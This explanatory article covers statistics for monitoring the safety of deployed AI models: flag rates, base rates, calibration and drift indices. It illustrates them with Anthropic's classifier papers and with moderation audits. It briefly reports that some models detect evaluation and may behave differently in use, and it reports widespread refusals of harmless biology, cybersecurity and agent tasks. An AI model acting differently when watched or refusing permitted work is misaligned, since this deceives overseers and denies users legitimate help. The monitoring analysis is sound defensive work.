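# Metrics for monitoring the safety of deployed AI models

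## What is measured at each level, and how error rates relate

Safety monitoring measures how a deployed AI model behaves in use. The operator (the model's developer, or a company with a product built on it) runs automated checks on live traffic, has people review some of what the checks flag, and calculates rates from the results. The operator uses these rates to help decide, for example, whether to suspend an account or withdraw a model version.

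Developers also test models before release, but these tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts drawn from the same traffic has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. A service with 10 million requests a day would produce about a thousand such answers daily. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes other limits that longer tests would not remove. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what people do with a product. The same model can also answer the same input differently on two occasions. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they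 may behave differently in ordinary use. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. In NIST's view, the proof supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating, though the limits described above do not depend on it.

Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as any measurement in that period, continuous or not. They limit the scope to the system and the components it directly interacts with, which excludes data such as adoption figures and economic trends. Within that scope they distinguish six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service is consistent), human factors (whether it is transparent to people and of high quality), security (whether it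 withstands attack and misuse), compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts. Safety problems can fall under different categories. For example, tricking a model into giving weapon instructions is a security problem, while a model's flattery of its users falls under human factors.

They also found that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all at an early stage. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked for baselines and for agreement on which deviations from them should trigger a review. Little of this had changed by November 2026, when MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* described NIST's plans to work on common concepts for observing AI behaviour. The plans had no deadlines.

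Loose terminology directly affects incident counts. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a voluntary guide published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, introduced the term "SI control incident" (SI, for super intelligence, is the current administration's name for AI). The term covers an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. Two operators could therefore log the same damage but report different incident counts.

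### Five levels of counting

Safety metrics can be grouped by the unit they count: the request, the session, the user, the model version or the whole system. This grouping is not an official standard. NIST's six categories divide the field by purpose, and *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), written for health care, proposes organising monitoring by the model capabilities that a task draws on. Grouping by unit makes the denominator of every rate explicit, and each unit reveals a failure that the others tend to hide.

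| Level | Unit counted | Typical metrics | A failure that only this level reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One user input together with the model's response | Flag rate, false positive rate, recall | One harmful answer in an otherwise ordinary conversation |
| Session | One continuous conversation or agent run | Share of sessions with a flag; change in risk from start to end | Escalation in which every request looks acceptable by itself |
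| User | One person or account | Number of users with repeated flags; share of users at risk | A harmful project that one person spreads over many harmless-looking sessions |
| Model version | All responses from one version | Rate of harmful answers to the same prompts, before and after an update; refusal rate | Behavioural drift: the new version answers the same kind of input differently |
| System | All activity of the operator's models, checked or unchecked | Monitored share; detection delay | Unsafe activity in a place that no check examines |

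The choice of unit can change a rate tenfold without any change in behaviour. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day in a million sessions of ten requests each, and 1,000 of the requests are harmful. The rate per request is 1 in 10,000. If each harmful request is in a different session, 1 session in 1,000 is affected. If they are all in the same 100 sessions, 1 session in 10,000 is affected, and the operator faces a small group of persistent users rather than the widespread problem it might have suspected.

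Not every operator can count at every level. Microsoft offers customers of its Azure OpenAI service a count and a list of "potentially abusive" users, meaning users with a pattern of abuse over time, but the detection relies on user information that customers send with their requests. A customer that sends none can count requests but not users. System-level counts miss activity that leaves no record with the monitor, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to map and restrict the channels through which an agent could run a model unmonitored.

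### One request, from score to label

Most of the metrics in the table start from the same pipeline. For example, a user might upload a frame from a war film to a chatbot and ask what it shows. The frame is the worked example in *Moderation*, OpenAI's developer guide to its free content classifier (a model that sorts content into categories).

The classifier gives the image a confidence score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories. The image scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The classifier then applies a threshold to these scores and flags the image for violence but not for graphic violence. Operators can use these flags or set their own thresholds on the scores.

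When content is flagged, the operator decides how to respond and might filter the content, send it to a reviewer or act against the account. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and warns against using them to block content automatically. Timing limits the options when a chatbot displays its answer as the model writes it, because the scores for that answer arrive only after the full text is written, and by then the user may have read most of it.

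Human reviewers then check some of the flags. According to Microsoft's documentation on abuse monitoring, authorised employees look at flagged prompts and responses and "either confirm or correct" the automated classification. A reviewer looking at the war film would probably agree that it depicts violence but find nothing wrong if the operator's policy permits films. The flag is then a false positive even though the classifier recognised the content correctly, because the policy defines what counts as harmful. Similarly, a model's refusal to help with a weapon can trigger a flag simply because it discusses the weapon.

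The reviewer's decision becomes the label, and the operator stores it with the request. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends logging more than prompts and responses, including the model version, safety detector outputs, policy decisions and any user approvals. Without the model version, an operator can't later tell whether a change in its rates began with an update.

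Requests drop out of this pipeline at several points and are counted as safe if logging is careless. The classifier can return an error instead of a score. An image submitted without text gets a score of 0 in every category that supports only text, which looks identical to a clean result even though the classifier checked nothing in those categories. Microsoft does no human review for customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring, so their flagged requests never get a reviewer's label. The flag rate should therefore be the number of flagged requests divided by the number of requests checked, and an operator should publish the two numbers together.

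### The four outcomes of a check

A check can flag a harmful request (a true positive) or a harmless one (a false positive), and it can pass a harmless request (a true negative) or a harmful one (a false negative). In the earlier example, the service receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A check that catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would be good by most standards.

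| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- **Prevalence** (θ) is the share of all requests that are harmful: 1,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.01%.
- **Recall** (r) is the share of harmful requests that the check flags: 900 / 1,000, or 90%.
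- **False positive rate** (f) is the share of harmless requests that the check flags: 9,999 / 9,999,000, or 0.1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged requests that are harmful: 900 / 10,899, or about 8%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. The first is a share of harmless requests, and the second is a share of flags. In this example the false positive rate is 0.1%, but about 92% of the flags are wrong. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones. This is the base-rate effect. The check is still useful, because a reviewer who reads flagged requests finds a harmful one in every 12, compared with one in every 10,000 for a reviewer who reads at random. But because most flags are wrong, automatic punishment based on a single flag is hard to defend.

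Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as the check. With recall and false positive rate held fixed, the same check has a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half harmful, 90% where 1 request in 100 is harmful, and 47% where 1 in 1,000 is. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-moderation service, accounts for this by recomputing precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even the lowest of these is a hundred times the prevalence in the example above.

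*SITO* also computes a cautious version of the figure, using the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper limit for the false positive rate. This matters a good deal when the test set is small. Suppose a check makes no false positives on 300 harmless cases. Its measured precision is 100%, but the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval (the kind of confidence interval *SITO* uses) for its false positive rate is about 1.3%. At that rate, the example service would have more than 120,000 false flags a day. Having no false positives on a few hundred cases is therefore very weak evidence that a check is usable at that scale.

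The four rates also differ in how much reviewing they require. Precision needs only a sample of flagged requests and a reviewer to label them. Recall and prevalence also depend on the harmful requests that the check passed, and in the example there are 100 of these among nearly 10 million unflagged requests. A reviewer sampling at random would read about 100,000 unflagged requests for each miss found. Much of what Rao and colleagues report about missing "ground truth" (reliable labels to compare with a system's outputs) results from this difficulty. Labels from live use are often late, expensive or absent. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a measured rate needs a correction for label error, as Pinterest's daily samples will illustrate. Some kinds of harm pass the checks altogether, and Anthropic's Clio tool is one remedy for these coverage gaps.

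Error rates also differ between levels. Suppose the check falsely flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and the operator counts a session as flagged if any request in it is flagged. A harmless session of ten requests then has about a 1% chance of a false flag, and a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests over a year has a 63% chance of at least one. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster, so that most users get no false flags and a few, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses, get many. Microsoft looks for patterns in the frequency and severity of a customer's flags before human review, and notifies the customer only once a threshold of abusive behaviour has been confirmed.

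### Why the flag rate cannot stand alone

The flag rate is the cheapest safety metric to produce, since it requires no reviewers. It is also the easiest to misread. To see what goes into it, take N requests. Of these θN are harmful, and the check flags a share r of them. The other (1 − θ)N are harmless, and the check flags a share f of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

**flag rate = r·θ + f·(1 − θ)**

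In the example, the flag rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999, or about 0.109%. Harmful requests contribute 0.009 percentage points of that and harmless ones contribute 0.1. When harm is rare, the flag rate therefore mostly measures the check's false positives. If the number of harmful requests doubled, the flag rate would rise from 0.109% to 0.118%, which is easy to mistake for noise. If the check lost half its recall, flags would fall by about 4%, which an operator might misread as a drop in harmful requests.

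Suppose the daily number of flags jumps from 10,899 to 20,000. The count depends on prevalence, recall and the false positive rate, so the increase alone doesn't show which of them changed. If recall and the false positive rate have stayed the same, prevalence must have risen about elevenfold, to roughly 11 harmful requests in 10,000, and the operator has an emergency. But someone may instead have lowered the threshold. A lower threshold still flags everything the old one did, so recall and the false positive rate can rise but not fall. With recall at 95% and a false positive rate of about 0.19%, the same 1,000 harmful requests also yield 20,000 flags. Error rates can also change without anyone adjusting the threshold. OpenAI says that it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service, and that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as a result.

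A change in traffic can also change the false positive rate, even when the check and its threshold stay fixed. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several monitors so that each flagged exactly 1% of a pool of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second pool, taken from another public collection and filtered the same way. Some harmful prompts may have slipped through the filter, but they are very unlikely to explain a doubling or tripling. The second pool had a different mix of languages, and more than a quarter of its prompts contained markers where personal details had been removed. An operator that opens its service in a new country, or signs a large customer with unusual documents, should expect its false positive rate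 to change.

The operator can tell these explanations apart with two more measurements, neither of which takes much work. The first is to review a random sample of flags. In the example, 200 flags would contain about 100 harmful requests if harm had risen elevenfold, but only nine or ten if the threshold had dropped. A shift in harmless traffic would also give a low count, so the operator should also run the current check on a stored set of old requests. If it flags a larger share of them than before, the check or its threshold has changed. If the share is the same, the new flags come from a change in traffic.

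## Flag rates and confidence scores on single requests in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published an unusual amount about how its checks score and flag single requests. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on permitted and forbidden content, from which Anthropic generates training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which appeared in January 2026 and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

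### From activations to a score

Anthropic's first generation of classifiers had one for the user's input and another for the model's output. The second generation judges the output together with the input, in two stages.

While Claude writes a response, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The first stage is a linear probe. It multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results:

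**z = W·ψ + b**

Here ψ is the activations at one token, and W and b are values learned in training. The result z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5, 3 to about 0.95, and −3 to about 0.05. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for the probe, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

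The system smooths the probe's logits so that one odd word doesn't flag an exchange. In training, it averages them over the last 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −3.25, which gives a score of about 0.04, while the odd token alone would score above 0.999. A run of 16 tokens at a modest logit of 2 would score 0.88. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running figure, so it needs to store only one number.

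The training labels also apply to whole exchanges, though a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. A naive method would teach the probe to flag such sentences wherever they occur. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token a weight that grows exponentially with its smoothed logit, so harmless openings count for very little and a high score in a harmless exchange counts heavily. False alarms need that heavy weight because a single alarm blocks the rest of the response. For the same reason, a long response has more chances to be falsely flagged than a short one, so an operator should expect the flag rate to rise somewhat if responses get longer.

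When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system refers the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two logits:

**z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)**

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final logit is −0.7, or a score of about 0.33. The probe's score still counts because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers (people paid to try to get past the safeguards), the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and the combination missed fewer harmful answers than either the probe or the classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixing weights for that comparison on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which makes the combination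 look slightly better than it is, although equal weights did nearly as well.

### Setting a threshold on a reference set

For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues ran each check on WildChat and set its threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of the conversations. With 100,000 conversations, for example, the threshold would be just below the 100th-highest score. Checks with very different score scales can then be compared because each has the same flag rate on the same data.

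An earlier two-stage design used a small classifier in place of the probe. Anthropic applied the 0.1% rule only to the second stage and set the first stage to catch the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. A first stage can flag exchanges more freely because a false flag only adds some extra computation, whereas a harmful exchange that it misses never reaches the second stage.

The rule fixes the rate more precisely when the reference set is larger. A set of 10,000 conversations would have only ten above the threshold, so sampling error alone would mean the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Even with a larger set, the rate changes when the traffic does, as it did for the monitors tuned on WildChat. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested models that judge images and text. Thresholds chosen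 for a 5% false positive rate on one benchmark's training data produced rates of 5.1% and 6.0% on its test data, depending on the scoring method, and 19.5% and 17.4% on a second benchmark.

By contrast, two systems with a flag rate of 0.1% on WildChat refused a smaller share of Anthropic's production requests, 0.073% and 0.038%, possibly because WildChat contains more suspicious conversations than Claude's traffic. But one system refused about twice the share of production requests that the other did, even though their rates on WildChat were the same, so an operator who sets a fixed rate on WildChat still has to check it against live traffic.

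### The shadow deployment of December 2025

Anthropic measured the final system's flag rate with a shadow deployment, in which a new check scores real traffic but its decisions have no effect on users. This lets the operator learn the flag rate before any user gets a wrong refusal. Anthropic ran the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe referred about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%.

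For every million exchanges, the probe referred 55,000 to the second stage, which flagged 500. The second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. If Anthropic had refused every exchange the probe referred, it would have refused 110 times as many.

The paper's main text attributes the refusal rate to the month-long shadow test, but a caption in the appendix attributes the rates of all four systems in the paper to the first week after deployment. The check can't refuse requests in a shadow test, so the figure is best read as the share of requests that the system would have refused.

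An operator should report the referral rate next to the flag rate, because the flag rate alone can leave out most of the requests that need further review. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes an extreme case, a defence that could allow a request, deny it or refer it to a human reviewer. Depending on how referrals are counted, the same run had a false positive rate of 11.70% or 1.51%, and a recall of 94.77% or 0.80%. The defence referred 68.5% of all traffic, which would make it impractical for most services whatever its other figures. Anthropic's referrals go to another classifier and take no human time, so a referral rate of 5.5% is manageable. With human reviewers, the same rate would mean 550,000 cases a day for a service that receives 10 million requests a day.

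### Four systems, and two figures for the oldest

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system with three predecessors. The cost column sets the added computing cost of the oldest system to 100.

| System | Added cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
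| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system is by far the cheapest, but it doesn't have the lowest refusal rate. Both of its immediate predecessors refused fewer requests.

The paper also gives a refusal rate of 0.38% for the oldest design, about five times the 0.073% in the table. The higher figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over the unguarded model in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That increase is about 19 conversations, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The 0.073% is for a version of the same design that Cunningham and colleagues built themselves.

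The rebuilt classifiers covered all four weapon types instead of only chemical weapons, which would tend to raise their refusal rate. But Sharma and colleagues set the 2025 thresholds to allow far more false positives: up to 5% on single-turn WildChat queries, and up to 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on longer conversations. The rebuilt system had to stay at 0.1%, and this stricter limit probably explains most of the gap in refusal rates. The difference in units may also have contributed, since one figure comes from a sample of conversations and the other is a share of queries.

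Other versions show how much a threshold can change the rate. An early prototype, which Sharma and colleagues had tuned to put resistance to attacks above almost everything else, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version with a similar purpose refused about 1.74%. Because a flag rate depends on a design's rules and threshold as well as the design itself, comparing two designs requires the same threshold rule for both. The final system's refusal rate was 87% lower than the published 0.38% and about 32% lower than the rebuilt version's rate.

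A low flag rate is of little use if the check misses harmful requests. These refusal rates don't measure recall, so the vulnerability counts serve as a proxy. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The newest system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on one successful attack in 198,000 queries. Its 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the oldest system's rate. If the two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the newest one about 15% of the time. Even that calculation treats queries as independent, although one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

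The query count depends slightly on the classifier because Anthropic, to exclude people who used the programme for other purposes, counted only queries from users whose requests the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. A red-team rate is also at best a proxy for recall in live traffic, where most people with harmful requests are less persistent than a paid attacker and some may be more skilled. The results still support the narrower claim that the large reduction in compute did not come with an obvious loss of robustness.

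### Is 0.05% a false positive rate?

Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as "the proportion of queries refused", which is a flag rate because it includes harmful queries. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post announcing the system, gives the same number as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which is a false positive rate. To measure a false positive rate, Anthropic would have needed labels showing which requests were harmless, and neither publication reports any for this traffic.

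The identity from the previous section, F = r·θ + f·(1 − θ) with F for the flag rate, shows how much the difference matters. Subtracting the false positive rate f from both sides gives

**F − f = θ · (r − f)**

The right-hand side is zero or positive whenever the check flags harmful requests at least as often as harmless ones, which any useful check does. The false positive rate then can't exceed the flag rate. Without that assumption, the limit is F/(1 − θ), which is nearly the same when harm is rare. So 0.05% is an upper bound on the false positive rate across all the traffic, and the post's wording, if anything, makes the system look slightly worse than it is.

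The bound says almost nothing about precision. The following values all fit a flag rate of 0.05%, assuming a recall of 90%:

| Prevalence of harmful requests | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.041% | 18% |
| 0.03% | 0.023% | 54% |
| 0.05% | 0.005% | 90% |

Every refusal in the first row is a mistake, while nine in ten refusals in the last row stop a harmful request. The false positive rate is tiny in all four rows, so users as a whole would hardly notice the difference. But an operator that wanted to suspend accounts after a flag would need to know which row applied, and it could find that out only from reviewers' judgements of the flags.

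### What the average hides

The bound also applies only to the average request. Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 classifiers on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. The false positive rate was 1.50% on the chemistry part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and 26.05% on the chemistry part of GPQA, which has much harder, graduate-level questions. The same classifiers raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

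These numbers are compatible because few people ask graduate-level chemistry questions. If 1 in 1,000 requests is such a question, a 26% false positive rate on them adds only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. The classifiers could therefore refuse about a quarter of a chemist's graduate-level questions while the overall rate stayed close to zero.

Exam questions aren't quite what users ask, so Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the exam questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough at chemistry. For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often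 than the separate classifiers did, but they don't give rates by subject.

The problem became more visible with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model from 2026. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators reported that the model refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Some of these refusals were deliberate, because Anthropic's classifiers block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, and Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic has chosen to accept false positives inside the margin, so a better classifier alone wouldn't remove them.

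By September 2026, an Anthropic help page listed biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but it gave no figures. Anthropic may have improved the classifier in the meantime. Both statements could also have been true at the same time if Anthropic divides false flags by all harmless traffic, while the testers divided refusals by biology questions.

Rates also vary between models from the same developer. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a screening layer for AI-assisted genome design, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of harmless biological sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 none. These figures don't separate refusals by the model from blocks by a classifier, a common difficulty for outside evaluators.

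Refusals are becoming a less reliable count of flags. According to Anthropic's post on these safeguards, when a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system now sends the request to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. The user may still get a useful answer, so an operator that counted only refusals would miss these flags. Operators should log the flag and the action separately, and report the flag rate for each subject and each model as well as overall.

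### Reading the distribution of scores

Two days can have the same flag rate while the scores beneath it look very different, so it is worth monitoring the whole distribution.

The simplest summary of the scores is a set of quantiles. The 99.9th percentile is the score that 0.1% of requests exceed. Anthropic's referral rate of 5.5% means the referral threshold sat at the 94.5th percentile of the probe's scores in that month's traffic. An operator can track a few quantiles from day to day. If the 99.9th percentile rises and the median doesn't, the service is probably receiving more requests that the check scores as dangerous. If every quantile moves on the day of an update, the check or the model has probably changed. Probes are particularly prone to such shifts because they read the activations of one specific model, and a new version may produce different ones.

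The number of scores near the threshold shows how sensitive the flag rate is to small changes. Suppose a check with a threshold of 0.90 flags 500 requests in a million. Lowering the threshold to 0.88 would increase flags by 80% if another 400 requests have scores between 0.88 and 0.90, but by only 4% if 20 do. In the first case, small shifts in wording or language can change the flag rate substantially, and the borderline requests are sensible ones for reviewers to examine.

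A confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the requests with a score near 0.9 are harmful. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts labelled requests into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the average score and the share of requests that are harmful, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of requests in its band. If a band has an average score of 0.9 and reviewers find that 70% of its requests are harmful, its gap is 0.2.

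Accurate classifiers can be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several safety classifiers and found that two of the most accurate, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence scores than LLaDA-Guard, whose average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0875. It also measured the overconfident error rate, the share of test examples that a classifier gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This rate is arguably more useful than ECE for an operator that acts automatically on high scores.

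The base-rate effect distorts calibration too. Suppose half the requests in a test set are harmful, and those that a classifier scores at 0.9 are harmful 90% of the time. Harmful requests are then nine times as likely as harmless ones to get that score. In traffic where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a request with the same score has odds of 9 to 9,999 of being harmful, or about a 0.09% chance. A classifier can therefore pass a calibration test and still give scores that are about a thousand times too high in live use.

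Whether poor calibration matters depends on how the operator uses the scores. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, describe a model that judges accounts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese content platform. Training on the platform's policies made the model's calibration worse, raising the ECE from 0.128 to 0.176. But at a threshold where 95% of its risk flags were correct, it found 71.3% of risky accounts, against 56.2% for the same model without that training. Wu and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which converts raw scores into better probabilities using a smooth curve that always rises. The ECE fell to 0.029, but the 71.3% didn't change, because a rising curve keeps the accounts in the same order and a threshold placed by rank still selects the same ones.

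Calibration can change how exchanges are ranked. Anthropic's final score adds two logits, so rescaling only one of them would change their relative weight and reorder the exchanges. Some calibration methods also merge neighbouring scores into ties. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* reports a case where a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless training examples could flag only 2.5%, because the next lower threshold would have added a large block of tied scores.

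Operators can also assign a different action to each range of scores. At Xiaohongshu, an older model picks out suspicious accounts, and a new model then sorts them. The new model automatically tightens restrictions on accounts with very high risk scores, releases those it confidently rates as harmless, and leaves the rest under the older model's treatment. The threshold for tighter restrictions is the 99th percentile of scores among accounts rated risky. These restrictions cover about 10% of the accounts the older model picks out, and the releases correct about 20% of its false positives. Wu and colleagues never automate decisions on a third, "undecided" class, because no threshold separates it well. They also withhold exact thresholds and absolute volumes, so outsiders can't check these results.

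Anthropic's two thresholds similarly divide exchanges into three bands. Most exchanges continue after the probe alone, about 5.45% continue after a second check, and 0.05% would be refused.

### The population stability index

With bands in place, an operator can ask whether the distribution has changed since a reference period. The customary measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. For each band, let q be its share of requests in the reference period and p its share now. Then

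**PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)**

The sum runs over all bands, and the index is 0 if nothing has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the common interpretation, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, between 0.1 and 0.25 a small one, and above 0.25 a substantial one. These cut-offs are conventions, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of metrics for medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2.

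Suppose 90% of requests had low scores last month, 8% had medium scores and 2% had high scores. This month the shares are 85%, 11% and 4%.

| Band | Reference | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 85% | 0.003 |
| Medium | 8% | 11% | 0.010 |
| High | 2% | 4% | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.026 |

Any safety team would want to know that the number of high-scoring requests has doubled, yet the index is only about 0.026, roughly a quarter of the customary alarm threshold of 0.1. The index is even less sensitive at realistic flag rates. If Anthropic's flag rate doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%, an index with two bands, flagged and unflagged, would be about 0.0003. The flag rate would have to rise about fiftyfold, from 0.05% to 2.6%, before the index reached 0.1.

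The fixed cut-offs also ignore sample size. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, sets out a proper test, based on earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo. With n requests in the reference sample, m in the new one and k bands, the quantity

**(n · m) / (n + m) · PSI**

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. For three bands, values above 5.99 occur by chance only 5% of the time. With 500 requests in each sample, the example gives 250 × 0.026, or about 6.6, so the shift is already statistically significant. In the other direction, samples of 100 requests sorted into ten bands would push the index above 0.1 about 83% of the time through noise alone.

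The test is less useful for large samples. With 10 million requests in each sample, an index of about 0.000001 is significant, and traffic changes by that much every day. The test also assumes that requests are independent, but real requests are grouped by session and user, so chance differences are larger than the formula allows. A large operator therefore learns little from a significant result and has to decide in advance how big a change in each band would matter.

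The formula also fails when a band is empty in one of the two periods, because it then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence in such cases, a related measure that stays finite. A small band can also dominate the total, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns, and set off an alarm about the whole population. In the example above, the high band contains at most 4% of the requests but contributes more than half of the index. That band is usually the one that matters in safety monitoring, so the operator should look at each band's contribution separately and give the top band its own alarm.

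Counting a model's decisions sometimes works better than analyzing its confidence. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested ways to detect a change in the mix of cases reaching a language model. Every detector based on the model's confidence missed the change, while a chi-square test on its decisions caught it in 95–99% of the streams. Confidence here measures certainty in the answer, whichever answer the model gives. If a classifier labels one request harmful and another harmless, each with 97% confidence, both count the same toward its average confidence, so a rise in harmful requests can leave that average unchanged. An operator should therefore monitor the harm score itself as well as the number of flags.

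## False positives found by human review in two audits of moderation systems

Two audits from 2026 compared automated content moderation decisions with people's judgements of the same items to find out how often the automated decisions were wrong. One sent cases with known labels to a commercial service, and the other had people and AI models judge the same social media posts. A chatbot operator could use both methods on its own traffic.

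### Labelled cases sent to a commercial service

*SITO* tested Tuteliq Detect, a service that screens messages for 15 kinds of harm, on six of them, including fraud, romance scams and bullying. Language models wrote the 2,332 test cases, about half of them harmful. A message counts as harmful if it comes from a perpetrator, a victim of ongoing harm or a bystander reporting an ongoing incident. A victim's account of a scam that is already over counts as harmless, because nobody needs to intervene. Many harmless cases closely resemble harmful ones. Some, called "minimal-edit contrasts", keep most of the words of a harmful message but drop the harmful element, such as a request for money.

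The service returns a risk score and a recommended action. *SITO* counts a case as flagged only if the service recommends intervening, such as by blocking the message or sending it to a moderator. If the service detects no risk, or only records the message, the case is unflagged. Under this rule, the service missed 14.4% of the harmful cases for gambling harm, even though its risk scores separated harmful from harmless cases perfectly. On this test set, a lower score threshold would have caught all the harmful cases without a false flag.

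The table gives the English results. The precision columns show the value calculated from the observed rates, with *SITO*'s cautious lower bound in brackets.

| Category | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 18% (8.3%) | 53% (32.1%) | 71% (49.9%) |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 34% (11.9%) | 73% (41.4%) | 85% (59.9%) |
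| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1% | 1.7% | 36% (12.8%) | 74% (43.4%) | 86% (61.8%) |
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0% | 100% (19.5%) | 100% (55.7%) | 100% (72.7%) |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0% | 100% (20.0%) | 100% (56.5%) | 100% (73.3%) |
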